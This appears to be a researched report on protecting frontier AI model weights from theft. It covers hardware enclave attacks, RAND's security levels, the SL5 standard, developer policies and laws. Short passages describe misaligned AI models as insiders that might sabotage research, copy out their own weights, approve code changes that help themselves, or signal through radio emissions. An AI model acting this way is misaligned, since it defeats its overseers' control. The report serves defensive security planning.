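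SecurityWeek reported that the researchers recovered attestation keys from Intel and AMD processors. This is worse than reading the memory of one machine, because a thief with such a key can sign false attestation reports. A key server that accepted a false report could send the key that decrypts the weights to an unprotected machine. According to The Hacker News (2025), the researchers said they could also use the stolen keys to bypass Nvidia's GPU protection, even though the interposer was not attached to the GPU.

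AMD said it wouldn't issue a fix because its technology was never meant to stop physical attacks (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Intel also kept its position unchanged (*TEE.fail*, 2025). In a separate statement on the earlier attacks, Intel (2025) said an extra protection on some newer processors could help against methods like Battering RAM, but the TEE.fail attack also works on those generations.

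The makers are right that they had excluded physical attacks. But that exclusion weakens the promise that a customer needn't trust the cloud operator, because the operator owns the building and employs the people who replace memory modules.

Intel advises customers to find out who physically controls the machines they trust. A developer could approve only specific processors that it knows are in guarded data centres. A thief would then need a key from one of those processors, because a key from a similar one bought second-hand wouldn't work. The signed report doesn't show where a machine is, which is one reason for separate proposals for chip-based location checks.

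The GPU's own memory may also be less protected than buyers expect. Asad and Grunseid describe the weights there as encrypted, but Yin and Wang say Nvidia only blocks access to that memory. Work inside the GPU runs at near-normal speed, which fits Yin and Wang's account. Physically reaching the memory would still be difficult because it sits in the same package as the processor.

Some attacks need no physical device. Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, a 2023 software attack on AMD's protection, and HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights using information that leaked from encrypted memory. Chipmakers can often fix software flaws with an update, but a developer has to install it and stop trusting machines without it.

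### The Weight Custody Manifest

Some customers want to run a developer's model on their own servers, for example because a government requires its data to stay in the country. In September 2026, the security company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for such cases. OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, said the standard "protects the model from the customer" (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

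The developer signs a list of conditions that the customer's machine must meet. When the machine asks for the key to decrypt the weights, a key server sends it a challenge that works only once. The machine includes the challenge in its signed report, so nobody can reuse an old report. The key server checks the report and releases the key only if the machine meets the conditions. The developer can withdraw access if the conditions change.

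OPAQUE says it tested the exchange on an Nvidia H100 GPU and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The public demonstration is much less convincing because it runs both sides of the exchange in one ordinary program, with made-up hardware evidence and a placeholder key. The accompanying 91 tests also use made-up certificates and skip the check of the GPU's signature. Passing them shows that the code follows its own rules, but doesn't show whether a real machine would keep the weights secret.

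The standard also provides no way to tell a genuine signature from one made with a stolen attestation key, as OPAQUE acknowledges. This matters more here than in a large cloud data centre, because a customer who wants to steal the model already has the server and could attach an interposer without breaking in or bribing anyone. For a very valuable model, the developer would therefore need some control over the building as well as the software.

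### Which attackers it can stop today

A well-built system should stop most OC1 and OC2 attackers who break into a server remotely. It would also make the weights much harder for many OC3 criminals to reach, since administrator access to the server would no longer be enough. They could still look for a flaw in the loader, and AI agents that find zero-days make this easier. A small loader gives the developer less code to check, and the developer can use the same agents to look for flaws before releasing it.

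OC3 also includes insiders, and keeping weights encrypted while the model runs stops them only if no single employee can change the rules for releasing the key. A criminal group could also bribe a data-centre technician. The equipment for TEE.fail would cost only $1,000 of a $1 million budget, so preventing the attack depends more on guards and searches than on the price of the equipment.

Confidential computing can't be expected to stop OC4 or OC5 attackers by itself. RAND recommends it for models that need protection from states, but only if the enclave resists physical attacks. Intel and AMD say their enclaves aren't designed to do that. The published attacks don't show whether Nvidia's Vera processor would do better. Even if it did, a state could tamper with the hardware before delivery or recruit someone who controls the key.

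## Security levels and standards for AI data centres

Confidential computing hides the weights while a model runs, but a thief can still bribe a technician or find a forgotten backup. A developer therefore also needs guards, staff checks, and rules about who may use the weights and how. In its 2024 report, RAND sorted such measures into five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each designed to stop the matching grade of attacker (OC1 to OC5). For example, a developer at SL3 should be able to stop crime syndicates and disgruntled employees, but not the state hackers in OC4.

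RAND wrote a benchmark for each level, listing the minimum a developer would probably have to do to reach it. Each benchmark includes everything in the lower ones. RAND offered them as a guide for security teams and warned that they weren't a complete standard or a set of rules for certifying companies. It also said that extra spending in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. For example, an employee may be able to sell a copy of the weights even if the software has no flaws.

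### What each level adds

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary cloud hosting, encryption, a second login step, a yearly internal review | No requirement |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Physical security keys for logging in, tests by outside experts, security staff on call day and night | No requirement |
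| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | A few central copies of the weights, strict limits on access, background checks | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading states | Physically separate machines for the weights, confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated networks, purpose-built devices, armed guards | 8 |

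An independent layer is a defence that should keep the weights safe even if every other defence fails. Testers attack each layer separately, and RAND counts the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system. Better-funded attackers have more zero-days to use, so more layers are needed against them.

SL3 also requires a security team of about two dozen people or 5 percent of the company's staff, whichever is larger. SL4 requires a team of about 100, including at least ten people with first-hand experience of state-level hacking, and the team can veto product decisions that would weaken security. To test whether the weights are isolated, the SL4 team also plants a program beside them that tries to copy itself and contact a machine on the internet.

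### Four controls from SL1 to SL5

| Level | Who can read the weights | Copies | Code beside the weights | Staff checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Relevant groups of employees | Mostly on cloud servers, with no limit on number | Software with a good reputation | Security training for new staff |
| SL2 | The whole relevant development team | Only on servers, never on laptops | Code written to US secure-development guidelines | Regular training and fake phishing messages |
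| SL3 | Up to 50 people directly, in an isolated room or network | A few central locations; up to 20 people can make more | Simple code with little outside software; two people approve changes | Background checks for everyone; screening every six months for people with access |
| SL4 | As at SL3, with special hardware at every outside connection | Only on physically separate machines | Approved programs only; changes wait at least 24 hours | Checks like those for US nuclear weapons staff |
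| SL5 | As at SL4, but nobody works alone | Only on isolated networks or in devices that can't output the weights | Software built in-house or by an extremely reliable supplier | Protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence; bodyguards for key staff |

The biggest change in access comes at SL3. Below that level, an authorised researcher can open the weight file and copy it. At SL3, even authorised staff have to work in one of three ways that make copying hard:

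- They use functions that the security team has approved, such as one that takes in text and returns only the model's answer. A function that returns a single weight wouldn't qualify, because someone could run it again and again to collect them all.
- They run any code they like on a server that lets out very little data. RAND limits this to 100 people.
- They work freely on an isolated computer, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. This is the route open to 50 people.

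Much of the software for debugging models or studying how they work needs full access to the weights, so it would fail all three tests unless researchers used it in the isolated room.

RAND's example figures for the limited server are hard to reconcile. It suggests a total output limit of less than 1 percent of the model's size per year, but also a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each of up to 50 accounts. For a 1-terabyte model, those accounts could together take out 60 percent of its size in a year. An attacker would have to control all 50 to take that much, but RAND advises developers to assume that a useful copy may be a tenth of the full size or less. A developer would do better to set the total first and divide it among the accounts.

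RAND doesn't limit the number of copies of a model's weights at any level. At SL2, it accepts that researchers may have made several untracked copies inside the company's network, as long as the same protections cover all of them. At SL3, several people, including a senior executive, have to approve each new full copy.

For models in everyday use at SL5, RAND proposed a sealed device that can run and fine-tune the model but cannot output the weights. It would resemble a hardware security module, which companies use to guard their most important encryption keys. RAND knew of no such device for AI and left many design questions open. RAND also asked for a casing that meets "Security Level 6" of the US standard FIPS 140-3, but the standard has only four levels.

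The rules on code are hard to meet because AI software depends heavily on third-party code. In December 2022, attackers targeted PyTorch, a popular tool for building models, with a malicious component called torchtriton, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). RAND thinks popular AI platforms would probably fail a strict SL4 review. To pass, a developer would have to work hard to secure them or build its own.

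More thorough staff checks begin at SL3, the first level that covers insiders. RAND also wants employees to know how to report worrying behaviour. It cites a US defence study of employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40 percent of those cases, people had noticed something worrying before the arrest. At SL4 the developer also vets its investors, because they might press it to weaken its security.

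### The SL5 standard

RAND's benchmark leaves developers to work out how to build an SL5 data centre. The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025 as a project of the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, is trying to provide the details. It brings together security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The task force published the first version (0.1) of its standard, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues' *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March 2026 and updated it in June.

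The standard has 43 controls in ten families, such as access control and personnel security. They are adapted from NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that many high-security organisations already use. This version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetting programmes, so a company that met all 43 would still have more to do. The aim is that by 2028 or 2029, frontier developers will be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

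The design has two parts, one inside the other. The outer part, the SL5 network, has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can link several sites, including offices, but every room with access has to meet rules based on those for US intelligence facilities. The inner part consists of weight enclaves, which hold the models that need SL5 protection and everything that has to read their weights. Each enclave is a group of machines that must all be in one facility, unlike the enclaves in the last section, which are protected areas of a chip's memory.

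A research job would go through roughly these steps:

1. A researcher, or an AI model, writes the code in the outer network. Nobody may program interactively inside an enclave.
2. The security process tests the code, and the developer adds a digital signature.
3. The AI chips in the enclave check the signature and refuse to run anything unsigned.
4. The enclave shrinks the results, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning.
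5. The results leave through a connection with a physical cap on its bandwidth.

Anything too large for that connection has to leave on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues do not specify a size for the cap because it depends on the size of the model and on how long a theft the developer will tolerate. They also note that the cap works only if the model is much larger than the results researchers need.

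Signatures alone aren't enough, because an attacker might combine approved operations in an order that leaks the weights. Chips on the market have no protection against this. The standard suggests having the chip check the order of operations, or having it run only larger blocks of code that the developer has verified as a whole.

The racks inside an enclave also need shielding that cuts radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. Without it, a state could pick up secrets from the machines' emissions, or an advanced AI model might learn to send messages by varying them.

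Staff fall into five sensitivity levels. Only people at the top level may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. The company would rescreen them every 13 months, rather than every six months as RAND suggests at SL3, but would also monitor them intensively.

### Training across several sites

Developers increasingly want to train one model across several data centres because a single site may not have enough power or cooling. Guo and Tomlinson give the example of Microsoft, which connects distant data centres with dedicated fibre-optic cables so they can train a model together in nearly real time. The sites must keep exchanging corrections to the weights, called gradients.

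The SL5 standard would rule out training of this kind for the most protected models. Each weight has its own 16-bit correction, so a full set for a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes. At a limit of 100 gigabytes a day, sending one set would take 20 days. The standard also forbids direct network links between enclaves, so the developer would have to carry the data between sites on disks.

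Thiergart and colleagues accept that such training may be infeasible. They mention a speculative alternative: several sites do reinforcement learning separately and exchange corrections once a day on physical media. They also list as an open question whether anyone can secure long-distance connections against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. If so, a later version could relax the rule. Otherwise, the developer has to find one site with enough power for its largest training runs or change how it trains.

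### AI systems as insiders

The standard lists misaligned AI models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend, as a distinct kind of insider threat. Such a model might sabotage research or try to copy its own weights out of the data centre. Version 0.1 has no measures specifically for this threat. Thiergart and colleagues argue that defences against states overlap substantially with those against AI, and they expect later versions to address the AI threat more directly.

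The bandwidth cap and the rule on signed code work the same way whether a person or the model itself is trying to get the weights out. The standard also confines experiments that AI models write and run to restricted environments in the outer network. But background checks and employment contracts don't apply to a model, and the model has to be inside the enclave to run. If a developer also uses the model to review code for the enclave, the model could approve a change that helps it. The developer would need a separate rule about which security decisions the model must not make.

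### What NIST has drafted

The US government's own work is less advanced. Guo and Tomlinson's draft, known as SP 800-239, came out in July 2026 and was open for comments until 25 September. It compares AI data centres with the supercomputers that scientists use, for which NIST already has security guidelines, and divides them into four zones:

| Zone | What happens there | Examples of threats |
|---|---|---|
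| Computing | AI chips train and run models | Customers who break out of their part of a shared machine, data left in a chip's memory |
| Data storage | Servers keep training data and models | Theft of models, tampering with training data |
| Access | Users and administrators connect | Distillation, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its instructions |
| Management | Operators assign work and monitor the system | Hijacking of the small processors that control servers remotely |

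The remote-control processors are dangerous because they work independently of a server's operating system. An attacker who takes one over may be able to alter the software that starts the server, and such changes can remain even after the hard drive is replaced.

Shared data centres also face what the draft calls a "trust dilemma". Customers want to hide their data, the model's owner wants to hide the weights, and the operator has to protect the machines from both. The draft also treats AI agents as insiders because they can act on their own within the system.

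Guo and Tomlinson recommend logging requests and answers, checking every user and device continuously, using confidential computing, and requiring human approval for critical actions. They suggest some high-security centres could limit the speed of incoming and outgoing data. These are sensible basics, but the draft doesn't grade attackers or specify how much protection is enough, so developers couldn't use it to show that they had reached SL3. It also leaves buildings, power and cooling, suppliers and staff to a separate project, although several of the attacks RAND lists as most effective for states involve those areas.

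The draft acknowledges that AI data centres lack established standards. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy found the same gap in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* and recommended a standard that starts with today's best practice and adds protection against attacks by states in later phases. Existing rules for other data centres are hard to apply to AI data centres. In *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, warns that ordinary monitoring tools may not cope with the amount of data that AI systems move, and that operators may hesitate to shut down machines after an attack because lost computing time is expensive.

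The European standards body ETSI has published security requirements for AI computing platforms, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*. RAND is also working on a standard for SL3. The agenda for a July workshop at NIST (2026) lists a talk on it by RAND's Jair Aguirre, but RAND doesn't appear to have published the text, so for now developers aiming for SL3 have only the 2024 benchmark, even though the hardest level has a detailed draft standard.

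### Whether anyone can reach SL5

RAND wrote in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible". It didn't believe that off-the-shelf products could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Its experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

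How secure a data centre can be depends partly on what it is for. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* argues that developers could already use proven technology to build highly secure centres for running finished models. The centres would use one-way data links and components with mathematically verified behaviour. They would also have fixed software, few connections and very few visitors, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a set of slides by Comer and Young from March 2026, also favours special-purpose designs and says that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre "has limited upside".

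A research laboratory is much harder to protect than a centre of this kind, because its staff constantly change the code and need to study the model closely. The SL5 standard is meant for such laboratories, and it depends on things that AI companies can't provide alone. For example, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the server's main processor to isolate their memory, and Nvidia excludes physical attacks from the protection it promises. Chip designers would have to add better protection years before the chips go on sale. Private companies also can't vet staff as thoroughly as a government can, and no one has a reliable way to detect training data that a skilled attacker has tampered with.

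Even a company that met the standard would struggle to prove it. The standard lets the company's own chief security officer approve its facilities, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this gives any meaningful assurance. In a study of how to enforce AI security standards, RAND outlined stricter options, including government enforcement for developers of high-risk models and certification by an industry group.

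Time is also short. The standard is mainly for developers that are close to fully automating AI research, and it notes that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, when the task force's own target period begins. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that on the default path, SL5 will probably come too late for the automation of AI research. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to speed it up. The version published by the think tank IFP calls for US security agencies to help examine AI companies' software, which can run to billions of lines of code.

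### What it would cost in research speed

Neither RAND's 2024 report nor the SL5 standard gives an overall estimate of how much security measures would slow research. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would hurt productivity and collaboration. Some insisted that a company had to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or impossible. They also argued heatedly about limits on outgoing data. Some thought these would barely affect normal work, while others thought they would severely disrupt it without stopping a thief.

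The delays would add up. At SL4, an engineer who finds a bug in code that handles the weights has to wait at least a day for the fix to go live. At SL5, a researcher studying how the model works has to write each test outside the enclave and have it approved before running it on the weights. If a typo makes the test fail, the researcher has to correct it and get approval again.

Better tools could reduce these delays. RAND expects well-designed interfaces to let many people work with a model without being able to copy it. The SL5 standard applies its strictest rules only inside the enclaves and lets researchers try out code more freely in the outer network. The least capable models can stay out of the enclaves. How much this helps depends on how often researchers need the weights of the most capable model, which probably varies a lot between teams.

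A developer would also lose income, because the SL5 network can't serve customers over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues expect the loss to matter less as more of a model's value comes from its use in the developer's own research. But a company that still needs income from customers would have to offer them a less protected model, or weaken the protection on its best model once it goes on sale.

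### Where companies stand now

The leading developers appear to be well short of these plans. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), the Financial Times reported in December 2026 on security reviews that found both companies highly vulnerable to state hackers. Two anonymous people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3, though there is no official test for that level. Still, the rating fits Anthropic's description of its 2025 security measures, which it aimed at criminals and ordinary insiders but not at states.

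An SL3 rating may offer less protection than it did in 2024, because AI agents have since made criminals more capable. Moving to SL4 would take separate machines, new hardware and a security team that can overrule product managers, all of which would slow a company down relative to its rivals. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that the US government should therefore treat these companies' security as a national responsibility rather than a business decision.

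## What developers promise and what the law requires

The leading AI developers have largely decided for themselves how well to guard their weights. Most have published a policy promising stronger security if a model becomes able to do something dangerous, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. These policies differ in which attackers they cover, and the companies can rewrite them. The European Union, California and New York have added legal duties, but these leave most of the choice to the developer.

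### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic has published every version of its policy, so outsiders can see how its promises have changed. In 2025 it sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model needed the ASL-3 security standard if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company.

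ASL-3 was meant to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state hackers who attack many targets at once. It excluded states that single out Anthropic, along with about ten other groups with comparable resources. Anthropic reasoned that models at this level wouldn't make such attackers much more dangerous.

| Version | Insiders | State attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Covers most, but not "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | Covers broad campaigns, but not attacks aimed at Anthropic |
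| 2.2 (May 2025) | Covers only insiders without access to systems that process the weights | Unchanged |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Keeps ASL-3 protections; recommends that the industry guard even against insiders with "maximal levels of access" once AI can automate research | Recommends about SL4 for the most dangerous models, but doesn't promise it |

Anthropic greatly widened its exclusion for insiders between March and May 2025. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* had promised in March to deal with "most insider risk". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) promised to deal only with "basic" insider risk and excluded all "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". A footnote defined a sophisticated insider as anyone who had access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. This would include an engineer with such access even if they had no skill at spying.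 The change took effect eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

Anthropic explained the change in the policy's changelog. It was concerned that many people would get a model without safeguards, and it thought a jailbreak (a way of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) was more likely to cause this than theft. It also argued that employees added little to the risk because few of them could steal the weights. This argument is weak if the thief publishes the weights. After one person posted LLaMA's weights, anyone could download them.

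The 2025 policy also set a higher threshold, for models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. These would need at least an ASL-4 standard, which would protect the weights from states. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and separated what it would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that earlier versions had committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic now argues that if it paused while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace and the world could be less safe.

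Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. The policy's threshold for automated research covers models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automated research. The industry recommendation at this threshold is security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, test its models and safeguards, and publish the results.

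On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that Anthropic based this on the models it expects to build, and that a day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Anthropic has therefore reached the point where it thinks a developer should have about SL4 security, but the people who spoke to the Financial Times put its security at or just below SL3.

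The 2025 policy might not have forced Anthropic to do more, because a footnote in the March version allowed the company to lower its requirements if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without similar protection. In the current policy, Anthropic promises delays if it has a clear lead, or if all its closest competitors can show that they have contained the risks. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition applies.

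On 30 November, Anthropic chose to delay its next frontier model by six weeks, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could grow "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The main reason was to develop safeguards against unauthorised hacking by the model, which is a different problem from the theft of its weights.

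### What other developers promise

Other developers give fewer details about the attackers they expect. They also replace their policies from time to time, so the table gives the date of each version.

| Developer and document | What triggers stronger security | Attackers it aims to stop | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | "High" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement | Doesn't grade or exclude attackers; requires threat models and layered defences | An internal safety group, company leaders and outside security auditors |
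| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) | Set levels of ability in areas such as weapons, hacking and AI research | SL2 for weapons and hacking, up to SL4 for a model that can replace teams of AI researchers | Internal review bodies |
| Meta, *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) | Significant help with a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack | Hackers and thieves, without grades | Company leaders |
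| xAI, *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) | None; the promise applies all the time | A "motivated non-state actor" | Mainly xAI |
| Z.ai, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (May 2024) | None for the security of weights | Insiders and outside attackers, without grades | Nobody named for weight security |

Google DeepMind's framework is the easiest to compare with RAND's levels, but the company presents the levels as recommendations and notes that their value depends on other developers taking similar steps. OpenAI set a stricter rule for its highest category, "Critical". In the 2025 version of its framework, it promised to halt further development of any model in that category until it had worked out what safeguards and security would be sufficient.

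xAI's promise covers criminals but implies nothing about states. Meta's framework would restrict access to a model in its highest risk category to a small number of experts, but promises to prevent theft only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The last two words leave room for a company to decide that a defence costs too much.

Z.ai, then known as Zhipu AI, was the Chinese developer among the 16 companies that signed the commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories promised to invest in cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders "to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". Z.ai publishes the weights of many of its models, so for those models this protection matters mostly before release. The same is true of open-weight models from Meta, which Tom's Hardware listed in 2026 among the developers that already publish weights.

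### Duties in Europe, California and New York

The EU's AI Act sets the broadest legal duty. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for both the model and its physical infrastructure. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

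A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives developers one way to show that they comply. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer must set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, which must include "non-state external threat actors, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". The developer must then adopt the code's listed measures or alternatives that achieve the same objectives. The measures cover encryption, limits on access, checks on staff and security testing. The code also counts a model that tries to copy out its own weights as a kind of insider.

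The code doesn't explicitly require developers to protect against attacks by states. A developer that expects such attacks could hardly ignore them, but the developer makes the initial judgement about which attackers to expect. The security commitment also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights the public can already download.

If someone steals the weights, a developer that signed the code has to send the EU's AI Office an initial report within five days of learning about the theft. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, but it still has to obey the AI Act and must show in some other way that its protection is adequate.

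California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, their "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", whether by "internal or external parties". The law doesn't set a minimum level of security, so a developer could comply with a modest plan if it described the plan accurately and followed it. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework.

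SB 53's rule on reporting incidents leaves a larger gap, because it counts theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A spy could steal a frontier model's weights and run them in secret for years without the developer having to report the theft under that part of the law. The EU code is much stronger on this point because it requires the theft itself to be reported.

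New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version required developers to describe reasonable protections against unauthorised access that could lead to critical harm, "including by sophisticated actors". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after she and legislators agreed on changes that brought it much closer to California's law. The amended law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers.

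### Voluntary federal measures

The federal measures announced in 2026 are mostly voluntary. An executive order on government access to models before release also told agencies to work with willing companies to find and fix software flaws, according to NDTV's *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release*. This could make developers' networks harder to break into, but it doesn't require developers to protect weights.

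In September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

NIST's draft guidance on AI data centres is voluntary too, but it could become binding for some companies. The law firm Wiley Rein notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that the government has written earlier NIST guidance into its contracts. If it does the same with this guidance, a developer that wants federal business might have to meet the final version, even if Congress never passes a law.

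*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes such a law. Its five elements are risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace of development at the frontier. Weight security isn't a separate element, though an audit could cover it.

### Export controls on weights and on Claude Fable 5

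The US came closest to regulating weights directly in January 2025, when the Commerce Department issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Along with limits on chip exports, it included a rule that would have required developers to get a licence before sending certain model weights to most of the world. The rule covered only closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies from the US and 18 partner countries.

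An export licence controls where a company may send its weights, which can help keep them out of badly guarded data centres. It does much less to stop a thief, who would ignore the requirement. The rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would withdraw the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

In June 2026 the government used export controls very differently. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order, received at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent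 the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, which mostly consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. This account comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in getting its product back on sale. If the account is accurate, the order had nothing to do with stolen weights.

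The order also reached much further than the 2025 rule, which controlled copies of the weights, because it cut people off from the model's answers. US export law already treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, which helps explain why the order applied to staff. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation and advised companies to consider whether they need ways to check their users' nationality. Few software companies check nationality today, and stolen or borrowed accounts would make such checks unreliable.

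Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the law to set out a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic continued to release advanced models after the order, and Mythos 5.2 was on sale by November. The order showed that the government can shut down a leading model within hours, even though it had set no standard for how well the company must guard its weights.

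### Whether outsiders can check

Customers, researchers and the public can read a company's promises but can seldom check what it has done. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), for example, has a section on weight security, but the published version has redactions. Anthropic's policy requires a third party to review roughly once a year whether the company has followed its own procedures. The review doesn't judge whether those procedures work, so a company could pass it and still have weak security.

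A stricter check applies if a risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the redactions would prevent an outside expert from judging the risk. At least one independent reviewer must then see the full report, apart from anything Anthropic has to withhold for legal reasons, and publish an opinion on the reasoning and the redactions. The reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. November's announcement may not trigger this duty, because Anthropic says it expects future models to cross the threshold and doesn't think Mythos 5.2 has.

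Companies have good reasons for keeping some of this secret. A thief who knew which staff could approve access to the weights would know whom to bribe. In 2024, Anthropic described its planned defences only in general terms, to avoid helping attackers, on a policy page it last updated in May 2026. The plans included planting fake model weights to catch intruders, which works only if the intruders can't tell which files are fake. In July 2026, Anthropic replaced its promise to show the full risk reports to all its regular staff with a promise to show them to at least 200 people.

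The main argument against keeping security measures secret is that secrecy hides weak defences as well as strong ones. Cryptographers have long followed a principle from the 19th-century linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Some protections for weights meet this test, such as an upload limit, which slows down even a thief who knows the limit. Decoys and monitoring don't meet it, so a company has a better case for keeping those secret.

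A developer could publish how many people can read the weights, how long its upload limit would delay a theft, and how capable an attacker its outside testers imitated. These details would not help a thief much, and an independent reviewer could examine the rest of its security in private. But if the testers failed to break in, that would show only that they couldn't do it with the time and money they had. A state with a hundred times as much of both might still succeed.

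Governments could do the private checking, but they can be secretive too. In August 2026 the White House declined to publish the framework it planned to use for evaluating AI models. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who co-sponsored a bill to put oversight of frontier AI under civilian control, said this oversight belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026).

Anthropic has also started working with outside evaluators who have access similar to employees'. They could notice problems that a written report leaves out, although people who specialise in testing models may not be experts in stopping spies. Anthropic calls external review an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it.

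## Theft of cloud computing and model access

Someone with stolen login details can use a powerful model without stealing its weights. Cloud companies rent out chips by the hour and models by the token, and they charge whichever account the request comes from.

### Cryptojacking

Criminals were stealing computing power before today's AI models existed. In cryptojacking, they use other people's machines to mine cryptocurrency. A mining program makes huge numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle, and correct guesses earn new coins from the currency's network. On ordinary computers, the electricity often costs more than the coins are worth, but criminals can still profit because their victims pay for it.

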